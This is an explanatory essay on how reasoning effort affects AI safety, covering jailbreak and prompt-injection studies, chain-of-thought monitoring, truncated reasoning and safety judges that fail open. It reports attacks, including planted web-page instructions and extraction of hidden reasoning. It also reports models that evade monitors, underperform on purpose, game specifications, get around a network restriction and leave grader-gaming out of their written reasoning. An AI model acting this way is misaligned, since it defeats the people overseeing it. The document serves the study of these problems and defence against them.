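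In an example from OpenAI, a user sent the company's o1 model a disguised request for a way to pay that the police could not trace. The model worked out what the request meant, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the policy on helping people break the law, and refused. A model that replied immediately would have had to get all this right while computing the first word of its answer.

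OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, without refusing harmless requests more often. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides its reasoning, so a cleaner test would take one model and change only how long it reasons. If the model applies the rules as it reasons, a very short chain of thought may end before it reaches the relevant policy, and a longer one should be safer.

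### Attacks on o1 at different levels of effort

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran this test on o1-preview and o1-mini. They raised deployment-time compute by asking for more reasoning, without training the models against the attacks or describing the attacks to them. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts.

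In most of the tasks, it was clear whether the attack had succeeded. In the mathematics tests, the model had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In a browsing test, the attacker planted instructions in a web page to make the model output a particular word. Planting instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection.

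On the mathematics tasks, the attack success rate tended towards zero as reasoning increased, for any fixed amount of attacker resources. In the browsing test, it reached zero in most settings. For some attacks, the success rate rose at first, because with very little reasoning the model could not do the arithmetic that the attacker wanted.

More reasoning effort gave mixed results on requests for harmful information. o1's resistance to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, applied to 60 forbidden requests, rose almost steadily with effort. But an automated attacker that could learn from its failures usually succeeded within a few of its 25 allowed attempts at every level of effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the requests. Many were for information with legitimate uses, and the attacker found versions that OpenAI's policies arguably allow a model to answer. If so,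 the model was following its rules, and more reasoning about the same rules would not have changed the answer. The painkiller question is ambiguous in the same way.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five effort levels they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried each successful prompt on the other four levels.

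| Effort level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per new success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

If every attempt had the same chance of working, these averages would imply a success rate of about 9% per attempt at the lowest effort level and 4% at the highest. A person making ten attempts would succeed at least once 61% of the time at the lowest level and 36% at the highest. More effort helped, but the model remained far from secure against determined people. With 20 successes per level, each average has a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value, so the differences among the middle levels are not meaningful. Raising effort above the third level added almost no protection against reused prompts.

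Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to stay safe under attack. It must be able to tell instructions from data, rules must exist that cover the case, the model must know those rules, and it must apply them correctly to a request unlike any in its training. They claim that extra reasoning helps only with the last of these. OpenAI's web summary of *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) adds that attackers can sometimes make the model reason very little or waste its reasoning. An operator can at least detect unusually short reasoning automatically.

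### When other people can read the reasoning

OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought from users, but many open models show theirs. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The software made a model answer when it reached its budget and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

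The table gives approximate results for particular models. The first three rows judge only the final answer, and the last judges only the reasoning.

| What counts as success for the model | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer ignores planted instructions | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Its answer does not reveal a secret in its instructions | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Its answer refuses a harmful request | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
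| Its reasoning ignores planted instructions | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | below 20% |

The first three rows agree with the o1 results. Reasoning helped when the prompt contained a clear rule, such as an order to ignore instructions in the data, and made little difference to harmful requests. The last row shows the opposite trend. Wu and colleagues explain it with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, whatever came before it, the chance that a chain of L tokens reveals something is at least

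$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With p equal to 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much a lapse in the reasoning matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants instructions in a document usually wants to change the final answer or action, so a lapse that stays in the reasoning does little damage. But a secret key or a set of dangerous instructions does damage as soon as someone reads it, even if it appears only in the reasoning. On harmful requests, the share of safe reasoning fell by 20 to 40% as the reasoning budget grew. In the test with secrets, it fell by roughly 60% for R1-Qwen-14B.

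Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. Some models can use tools while they reason, so an unsafe step can take effect before the model answers. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reason resisted planted instructions 100% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 87% of the time with 8,000. The perfect score may partly reflect how little a model can do in 100 tokens. Wu and colleagues also cite a public competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

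### What training has to supply first

Zaremba and colleagues found one more exception when they showed a version of o1 images slightly altered to make models misidentify them. The attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% as compute rose to the highest level shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that the model could not apply a rule to an image it had already misread. Their "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis", or RICH, holds that extra compute helps more when the model's training data resembles the components of the attacked input.

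The researchers tested this on three related image-reading models with different amounts of earlier training on altered images. An automated attacker changed an image step by step until the model gave a specific wrong answer. They added compute by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt, which gave the model more text to process.

| Model | Training on altered images | Steps needed with no instruction | Steps needed with the instruction repeated five times |
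|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

FARE, the best-prepared model, gained the most from the repeated instruction. When McDonald and colleagues limited the attacker to smaller changes, closer to those in FARE's training, the repeated instruction raised FARE's figure from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This supports the hypothesis, because the same model gained more from the same compute when the attack was more familiar.

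In a second test, the models had to identify 200 altered images, with and without reasoning first. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for LLaVA, 9.5 for FARE and 11 for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but LLaVA's gain was only six images smaller than FARE's. A larger model, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, gained half a point, so size alone does not seem to prepare a model to benefit from reasoning.

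If RICH is right, the stopping rule's k, the rate at which computation removes risk, depends on training and may be close to zero for an unfamiliar attack. In that case, the rule is to spend nothing on safety reasoning and to put the money into training or a different kind of check. Such training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images, however. Delta2 identified 62% of them correctly without reasoning, compared with 69.5% for LLaVA.

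### How quickly the returns diminish

A model may refuse an explicit request for harmful help but fail to refuse when it has to infer the same aim from several statements in a long document. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests in both forms. When the request was explicit, on average at least 95% of responses were safe at every document length. When the model had to infer the aim, the average was 55% with no surrounding text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of it. Trouble combining the statements explains little of the gap, because GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, almost always succeeded on harmless versions of the task.

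Fu and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of the larger GPT-oss-120b. The table shows the share of safe responses when the model had to infer the aim.

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| Overall, as reported | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |

The overall figure for low effort cannot be a plain average of the scores at the three document lengths tested. Even a score of zero at the remaining length, 16,000 tokens, would give an average of 28%, which is higher than the reported figure. The overall score still clearly rose with effort. Going from low to medium effort added 37.6 points, while going from medium to high added 15.8 and more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

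High effort was almost no better than medium when there was no surrounding text, but it added 23 points when there were 64,000 tokens of it. An operator with a limited budget should therefore reserve high effort for long documents, where the extra reasoning prevents more harm.

Results for GPT-oss-20b, with 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, include the average length of the reasoning.

| Effort | Characters of reasoning | Safe | Did not recognise the harm | Gave a warning but complied |
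|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from recognising the harm. The stopping rule assumes a constant k, but here the unsafe share fell from 93% to 40% and then to 24%, which gives a k of about 0.52 per thousand characters for the first step and 0.26 for the second. Reasoning therefore became about half as effective per character, and a budget calculated from the first step would underestimate the remaining risk.

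High effort can still be worth buying despite diminishing returns. The second step added 1,935 characters, or roughly 480 tokens, which would cost 2.4 cents at GPT-6 Astra's prices. It prevented 16 unsafe responses per hundred, so it would pay for itself if each unsafe response did more than 15 cents of harm. However, about a quarter of responses were still unsafe at the highest setting. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if an automated judge gave it the worst of five scores, so some of the "safe" responses may have been partly harmful.

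A more cautious model can also refuse more harmless requests. Two versions of another model with extra safety training refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests, while the original refused 1.6%. Reasoning at deployment does not always have this effect. In Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.04% of harmless requests with extended thinking and 0.13% without it.

### Studies in which thinking made models less safe

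Many open models let the user switch reasoning on or off, and several research groups have found that switching it on makes the models less safe. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% for safety without reasoning and 52.0% with it. For a 7-billion-parameter Pangu model, the scores were 99.8% and 75.0%. The proposed explanation, which these scores are consistent with but do not test, is that every step of reasoning is another point at which a harmful request can lead the model to comply.

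Two studies of the Qwen3 family disagree about which sizes of model become less safe when they think. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested several sizes on 2,000 harmful requests and found that thinking increased the rate of harmful answers in all of them, especially the largest. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest and largest models riskier but the medium-sized ones safer. It suggests that small models lack the capacity to use the reasoning well, while the largest tends to help with everything and gives more practical detail when it does. Since both studies used the same family of models, they probably disagree because they used different requests or judged answers differently. A single benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how thinking affects a given model's safety.

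The content of the reasoning matters too. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that jailbreaks worked more often on both open and closed models when thinking was on. But placing a safety instruction inside the reasoning substantially reduced harmful answers. This is a crude version of what deliberative alignment is meant to achieve through training.

Reasoning can also help a model find loopholes that satisfy the literal terms of a task in a way its designer did not intend, which is called specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested six models at two effort levels. All six gamed specifications more often at high effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. Yet the two Claude models had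 their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning at all, so for them a little reasoning was apparently better than either none or a lot.

The newest results concern agents, which are models that act over many steps. *RT-Safe* (2026) tests models that control a body in a simulated world in real time. Across eight models, with 288 runs at each setting, raising effort above the developer's default increased the average number of collisions per run from 40.7 to 62.0, while task success barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.8%. OpenAI's Sol had the fewest collisions at medium effort, averaging 28.2 per run, compared with 36.8 at low effort and 31.5 at its higher setting. A likely reason is that the world keeps moving while the model reasons, so a better decision may arrive too late, as in Horvitz's example of the patient who gets worse while the computer calculates. Even at the default setting,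 only 0.7% of runs completed the task safely, so effort affected how badly the models failed.

Effort is an unreliable control even for ordinary performance. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which covers eight models and four benchmarks, models often solve more tasks in total at higher effort but fail some that they solve at lower effort. Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either, because agents then take more steps and reprocess their growing history at each one.

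### Browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8

One result seems to show that thinking makes a model easier to attack. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, taken from the system card Anthropic published on 28 May 2026. Professional testers tried prompt injection ten times in each of 129 web environments. With thinking on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without added safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. With safeguards and thinking off, none succeeded.

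The comparison between 0.5% and zero is less informative than it looks. Each rate comes from 1,290 attempts, so 0.5% is about six successes. If the attempts were independent, all six would fall on one side by chance only about 3% of the time. But ten attempts in the same environment are not independent, and one or two weak environments could account for all six successes. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,290 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%.

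A much better test would compare thinking on and off without safeguards, but VentureBeat gives no figure for thinking off without them. The published figures mainly show that safeguards mattered far more than thinking, cutting successful attacks by a factor of about 60.

This gap may matter less for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

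### What separates the cases

Distinguishing between turning reasoning on and making it longer resolves some of the disagreement. A developer may have trained a model's thinking mode differently from its direct answers, so turning it on can change much more than the amount of computation. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused harmful requests about equally often with 100 tokens of reasoning and with 16,000. This is compatible with the finding that the same model is less safe with thinking on than off.

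The remaining cases fit a simple extension of the stopping rule. Suppose that t units of reasoning reduce the original risk to p·e^(−kt), but that each unit also adds a small risk r of its own, by exposing a secret, triggering an unsafe action or causing delay. The total risk is approximately

$$p\,e^{-kt} + rt$$

The first unit of reasoning removes risk at the rate kp and adds it at the rate r, so reasoning makes the system safer only if kp is greater than r. k is high when a clear rule applies and the model has learned to use it, but close to zero when the rule is ambiguous or the model has misread the input. p is small when the model already handles nearly all such requests safely, which leaves little risk for reasoning to remove. r rises when outsiders can read the reasoning, when the model can act during it, or when the situation changes quickly.

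In the earlier example, the best budget was 6,900 tokens. If each thousand tokens of reasoning also adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of a $1,000 harm, the expected cost rises by a cent per thousand tokens. This doubles the effective price of reasoning and lowers the best budget to 6,200 tokens. The remaining risk rises from 10 in a million to 82 in a million, of which 62 in a million comes from the reasoning itself. An operator who measured only how well reasoning prevents the original harm would miss this added risk.

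These conditions favour higher effort for the painkiller chatbot if it hides its reasoning, cannot act while it reasons, and has clear rules about self-harm. They give little reason to raise the effort of an agent that handles customers' accounts, unless a separate check takes place after it reasons and before it acts.

### A record for a monitor to read

Longer reasoning can be worth the extra computation even when it does not improve the model's behaviour, because a monitor, usually another model, can read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour that do not appear in the answer. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 4.8, it found that the model tried to get around a network restriction in under 0.01% of the monitored completions. In some of these cases, the model had first considered in its reasoning whether the restriction was meant to apply to it. The final output alone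 might not have shown that the model had noticed the restriction and gone ahead anyway.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations. In some, the researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell that the change had affected the model. In others, the monitor had to identify which method the model had used to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated.

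In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more reasoning effort also helped, especially when it could read the other model's chain of thought. Monitoring worked poorly in some cases. For example, monitorability was very low on a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

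A recorded chain of thought is useful only if someone reads it and can act on it. The long chains of thought that help a monitor are also the ones Wu and colleagues found most dangerous to expose, so the operator should let the monitor read them but hide them from users.

### The monitorability tax

A large model does more computation for each token, so it can work out more internally before it writes anything. OpenAI expected this to make large models harder to monitor than small ones of equal ability. To test this, it trained a series of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of 100, ran each at several effort levels, and compared models at the levels where they performed equally well on mathematics, science and coding.

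OpenAI found that an operator planning to run a large model at low effort could often run a smaller one at higher effort instead. The smaller model would be similarly capable and easier to monitor, but would use more computation in total. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax, and also uses the term for the slight loss of ability that may come with the switch.

As an invented example, suppose a model with 70 billion parameters solves a task in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 7,000. At two operations per parameter for each token, the large model uses 140 trillion operations and the small one 280 trillion. By Leike's measure, the alignment tax is then 100% of the large model's compute. The user may also wait longer, because the small model writes seven times as many tokens in sequence. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time.

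The evidence is also limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The ability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might look worse on unfamiliar tasks.

OpenAI also tested a way to spend extra computation only when necessary. After a model answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything suspicious, and let the monitor read the reasoning that followed. This improved monitoring, especially for answers given at low effort. It helped less when the monitor saw only the follow-up answer, which suggests that the models' reasoning contained more relevant information than their replies.

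### Why Astra is harder to monitor

Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes escaped detection when researchers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

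Astra is safer than Sol by other measures. It is much harder to jailbreak, and it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The monitoring results also come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade detection, so they are much better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it does unprompted.

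They still weaken the case for accepting the monitorability tax. The 2025 results showed that longer reasoning was more informative in models that wrote fairly freely. If a model can choose what to leave out, a longer record may contain no more of the information a monitor needs, and a clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic found a milder version of this problem in Opus 4.8. Anthropic rated the match between the model's reasoning and its behaviour as very high, but its analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that, in a small share of training episodes, the model was considering how to satisfy its graders and leaving this out of its written reasoning.

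OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in a secret code within ordinary text. It therefore thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, because the model still has to write out its reasoning on harder ones. As models become able to do more without writing, monitors would be able to rely on written reasoning for fewer tasks, and OpenAI says developers need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on it.

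## What happens when the computation is cut short?

Raising the effort setting can make a model safer only if the model finishes its reasoning. A token limit, a deadline or an impatient user may stop it early. Stopping early makes the answer somewhat worse if reasoning models are anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they stop. It may leave no answer at all if they are closer to contract algorithms, which need their limit set in advance.

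### Cutting the reasoning and forcing an answer

Researchers let a model write out its full reasoning, cut the text at several token counts, and make the model answer from each fragment. Plotting answer quality against token count gives a measured performance profile. *LLM Complexity* (2026) does this at limits from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. It cuts every fragment from the same piece of reasoning, so differences along the curve come from the extra tokens rather than chance differences between attempts.

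Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, ran the test on seven models, using trip planning, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They cut off the reasoning at 100 to 800 tokens for trip planning and at 200 to 1,600 for the other tasks. They scored each trip plan by the share of its constraints it met, such as being in Dublin for a conference from day 10 to day 14, so a half-finished plan could still earn partial credit.

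The table gives each model's average score over all the cut-off points, then its score at the last one.

| Model | Trip planning | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 66.8 → 74.7 | 11.1 → 24.0 | 63.5 → 69.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 37.9 → 36.7 | 43.9 → 32.0 | 51.5 → 44.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.6 → 71.5 | 23.6 → 17.1 | 46.4 → 39.3 |

If a model's output quality never falls as its token budget grows, its final quality must be at or above its average. Grok-3 ends at or above its average on all three tasks. The other two models end below theirs on all three, so their quality must fall at some point. GPT-4o's trip plans were best at a medium budget and then got slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues found that with more tokens, GPT-4o revised valid plans and broke constraints it had already met.

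The Anytime Index, which summarizes scores across budgets, can hide such declines because it counts the best score reached so far. If a model scores 40, 60, 50 and 30 at four evenly spaced budgets, the index treats the last two scores as 60, which raises the average height of the curve from 48 to 57. A deployed system could match that only if it had a way to identify its second answer as its best. On the science questions, GPT-oss-120B has an index of 63.8, although its final score was 44.3. An operator setting a safety budget should look at the actual score at each budget.

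A model forced to answer early can also give a less accurate answer than its unfinished reasoning allows. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gave the unfinished reasoning to a separate model and asked it for the answer. Across 35 pairings of reasoning model and benchmark, the separate model was significantly more accurate than the forced answer in 21 and less accurate in none. Some of the accuracy lost by stopping early is therefore due to how the system extracts the answer, and an operator may be able to recover it without having the main model reason for longer.

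### Interrupting a model at work

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something outside a model interrupts its reasoning. They used three sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems, which took GPT-OSS-20B more than six minutes each on average. They stopped the models between 10% and 90% of the way through their usual reasoning.

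When the software ended the reasoning, the models behaved almost like anytime algorithms, with later stops generally giving better answers. But on hard problems they often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. In programming tasks they did this in code comments. Stopping early then saves less time than it seems to, and a plot of accuracy against reasoning tokens makes early stops look better than they are. If the operator hides the reasoning from users, they also see text they were not supposed to see.

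Asking the models to hurry produced a failure that Wu and colleagues call panic. The model ends its reasoning almost immediately, using less than 1% of the space it has left, and usually gives a wrong answer. Accuracy on hard tasks fell by up to 30%. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in about 30% of competition problems when the request came 30% of the way through, but in under 5% when it came at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20B model, at 52.8% compared with 30.7%. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason briefly from the start raised its panic rate on competition problems from 3.8% to 13.1%.

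Accuracy fell most when the models received new information. Wu and colleagues gave the models an altered problem and sent a correction partway through. When the correction came late, accuracy fell by up to 60%. In roughly 80% of the resulting errors, the model's reasoning either included doubts that the correction was genuine or did not incorporate it. Something similar could happen with the painkiller question if the user adds, while the model is still reasoning about the label, that a child has already swallowed the tablets.

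Adding a short note in the model's own voice, stating that the user had supplied the correction, solved the problem on the two easier mathematics sets but only reduced it on the harder tasks. An operator should add such a note only when the software has confirmed where the message came from, because otherwise planted instructions would also be attributed to the user.

These experiments cover mathematics and programming. Most use open models, because outsiders can't interrupt the reasoning of closed ones. A safety decision usually needs less reasoning than a competition problem, so stopping early may harm it less.

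### Wrong answers and missing answers

A curve of accuracy against budget does not distinguish wrong answers from unfinished ones. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) separates them using competing risks, a method from medical statistics that tracks patients who may die of one cause or another, or still be alive when the study ends. Similarly, a response can finish correctly, finish incorrectly or still be running at the token limit.

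Ten models each attempted the same mathematics problems ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt. One problem asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one attempt, Qwen3-8B answered correctly after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic error, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the limit.

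Two of the models had almost the same success rate but failed in opposite ways.

| Outcome of 13,870 responses | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12,115 (87.3%) | 12,235 (88.2%) |
| Wrong | 1,625 (11.7%) | 285 (2.1%) |
| Unfinished | 130 (0.9%) | 1,350 (9.7%) |
| Correct, as a share of finished responses | 88.2% | 97.7% |

The success rate is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of the finished responses. Qwen3 14B finishes 99.1% of its responses and gets 88.2% of those right, while Qwen3.5 9B finishes 90.3% and gets 97.7% of those right.

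A higher token limit could fix at most 130 of Qwen3 14B's 1,755 failures, or 7%, but up to 83% of Qwen3.5 9B's. Fixing the rest of Qwen3 14B's failures would require a checker or a better model. Qwen3 14B's late answers are also less trustworthy, because responses that finish beyond a certain length are more likely to be wrong than right.

Unfinished responses are also easier to guard against than wrong answers. Software can detect an unfinished response without extra computation and send a prepared message instead, but a wrong answer looks like any other answer. If software did this, 11.7% of Qwen3 14B's users would still receive a wrong answer, compared with 2.1% of Qwen3.5 9B's.

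Drawing more samples does little when responses keep hitting the token limit. Averaged over the ten models, ten attempts of up to 512 tokens produced at least one correct answer 51% of the time. Five attempts of up to 1,024 tokens, with the same maximum total, did so 81% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' model of single attempts, assuming attempts are independent, predicted 90% for the ten short attempts. Independence is a poor assumption here because a problem that needs 800 tokens will exceed a 512-token limit nearly every time.

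Jiang and colleagues also used their predictions to choose a model and a token limit for each question. With hypothetical prices, this cut costs by 53% compared with always using the best model, while correct answers fell only from 97.3% to 96.4%. Nearly all of that loss came from unfinished responses, which rose from 0.3% to 1.1%; wrong answers barely increased. Software can catch unfinished responses, but an operator who looked only at accuracy would not know that they made up most of the new failures.

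Recovering even some answers from responses that were cut short requires a minimum number of tokens. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) examines systems in which the reasoning and the answer share one token limit. At 128 tokens, nearly all the responses that hit the limit contained no answer. At 512 tokens, extra steps to recover an answer produced a correct one for 31.8% of the responses that hit the limit.

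### When a safety judge returns nothing

A shared limit is especially dangerous when the model is a safety judge, because other software acts on its verdict. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, replying to each with only a number from zero to one.

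With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the three returned any scores, because each used all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning and sent back an empty reply. With 500 tokens, they returned 299 of the 300 scores, and the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly. The prompts were probably easy to tell apart, so this is stronger evidence that 16 tokens is too few than that 500 is enough for real traffic.

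An empty reply produces no error message, so the outcome depends on how the surrounding software handles it. A system fails open if it treats an empty reply as safe, and fails closed if it treats one as unsafe. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. With the 16-token limit, a system that fails open delivers all 100, as if it had no judge. A system that fails closed stops all 100 but also blocks the 9,900 harmless requests.

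Leong measured the range in between for o3. The chance of getting a score with a limit of T tokens followed the curve

$$P(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(T-T_{50})}}$$

where T₅₀ is the limit at which half the prompts get a score and s is the steepness of the curve. For harmless prompts T₅₀ was 46 tokens and s was 0.173. For harmful ones T₅₀ was 117 and s was 0.047. The middle three rows of the next table use this curve, and the other two use the direct measurements. All assume that every score the judge returns is correct.

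| Token limit | Harmless requests scored | Harmful requests scored | Fails open: harmful requests delivered, of 100 | Fails closed: harmless requests blocked, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 46 | 50% | 3% | 97 | 4,950 |
| 80 | 99.7% | 15% | 85 | 28 |
| 164 | nearly 100% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The 80-token row is the most worrying. An operator who tested the judge on ordinary traffic would see it score 99.7% of requests and conclude that the limit was high enough. But a system that failed open would still let through 85 of the 100 harmful requests. Failing closed would stop all of them and block only 28 harmless users.

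The 80-token limit also saves very little money. Raising it to 500 would add cost only for the 113 requests that ran out of tokens. Each could use at most 420 more, or about 47,000 in total, which would cost $2.37 per 10,000 requests at GPT-6 Astra's output price.

The difference between harmful and harmless prompts may not carry over to other judges. Leong measured the full curves only for o3, with about 20 harmful prompts at each of the higher limits. The harmful prompts also had strings of adversarial text attached, so the judge may have needed more tokens because the prompts were long or strange rather than because they were harmful.

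People usually notice the damage when a judge fails closed, because blocked users complain, while a judge that fails open can stay broken for months. Failing closed can still mislead readers of the results. In an early test, Leong's software recorded empty replies as the highest risk score, so 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. Leong at first suspected the models' training.

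A larger token limit doesn't remove the need for a default. When Leong retested some of these models with at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still gave no usable score for any of ten harmful prompts. The software should therefore record a missing result as a failed check, separate from both verdicts. It can then retry with a higher limit, ask a different judge or send a prepared message. In the 80-token example, 85 of the 113 cases with no result are harmful, so a retry is well worth the extra computation.

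### When waiting is dangerous

A chatbot can usually delay a reply by a few seconds, but a car keeps moving while its computer plans. *SlackDrive* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a driving model that can use more or less of the detail in its camera images, running it at three settings on 10,439 recorded scenes. The study counted only collisions for which the car was at fault.

| Image tokens kept | Normal planning time | Average driving score | Scenes with a collision |
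|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 54 ms | 62.9 | about 1,560 |
| 432 | 84 ms | 81.2 | about 500 |
| All | 226 ms | 88.5 | about 175 |

More computation was clearly safer on average, but not in every scene. In a comparison of the two larger settings, 352 scenes had a collision only with the one that used less computation, and 26 had a collision only with the full model. An operator can't conclude from the average that extra computation will help in a particular case.

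These figures hold only if the car can wait for the plan. Pei and colleagues then slowed the chip by varying amounts, as other programs would in a real car, and scored any late plan as zero. With a limit of 180 milliseconds, the full model scored zero because every plan was late, while the 432-token setting scored 81.1. With a limit of 340 milliseconds, the full model reached only 52.2. Giving a slightly late plan zero is harsh, since a car could briefly keep following its previous plan, but the 432-token setting would probably still beat the full model at the 180-millisecond limit under a gentler rule.

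Their program, SlackDrive, chooses a setting before each planning step by looking at how slow the recent ones were. It allows a setting b if

$$L_0(b)\,(\mu + \kappa\sigma) \le \tau$$

where L₀(b) is the setting's normal planning time, μ is the recent slowdown, σ is how much the slowdown has been varying, κ sets the amount of caution and τ is the time limit. If μ + κσ is 1.7, the three settings should take at most about 92, 143 and 384 milliseconds. With a 180-millisecond limit, the program picks the 432-token setting, which has the best average score of those that fit. SlackDrive scored 83.3 at 180 milliseconds and 87.8 at 340, higher than any fixed setting at either limit.

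This makes the planner a contract algorithm whose time limit changes from step to step, so it depends on predicting delays. When the slowdowns came as random spikes, SlackDrive did worse than the best fixed setting. When no setting fits the time limit, SlackDrive runs the fastest one, which may also finish late. Even when that setting finished on time, its plans led to a collision in about 15% of the test scenes, so it is not a safe fallback.

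### Prepare a safe fallback first

A system that might have to stop early should have a safe fallback ready before it starts the heavy computation. It can replace the fallback whenever it completes something better. For the painkiller chatbot, the fallback is the stored emergency message. A small model might draft a short reply while the large one reasons, and the system would switch to either model's reply only once it had passed its checks. For an agent asked to change a customer's account, the fallback is to leave the account alone and alert a person. A car needs a manoeuvre its designers have already tested, because doing nothing at speed is not safe.

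The system should also reserve tokens for the answer. If a request has a limit of 1,000 tokens and an answer takes 300, it should end the reasoning at 700. A judge that returns one number still needs a few reserved tokens, and it should return a failed check if it uses up its reasoning tokens before reaching a verdict.

Preparing a fallback can delay the main answer. Suppose that 10% of full answers miss the deadline without a fallback and 12% miss it with one. If a full answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and the fallback f, preparing the fallback changes the average value from 0.90 to 0.88 + 0.12f, which is an improvement if f is more than a sixth. If giving no answer does harm, as it might for someone in an emergency, the fallback can be less useful than that and still be worth the delay.

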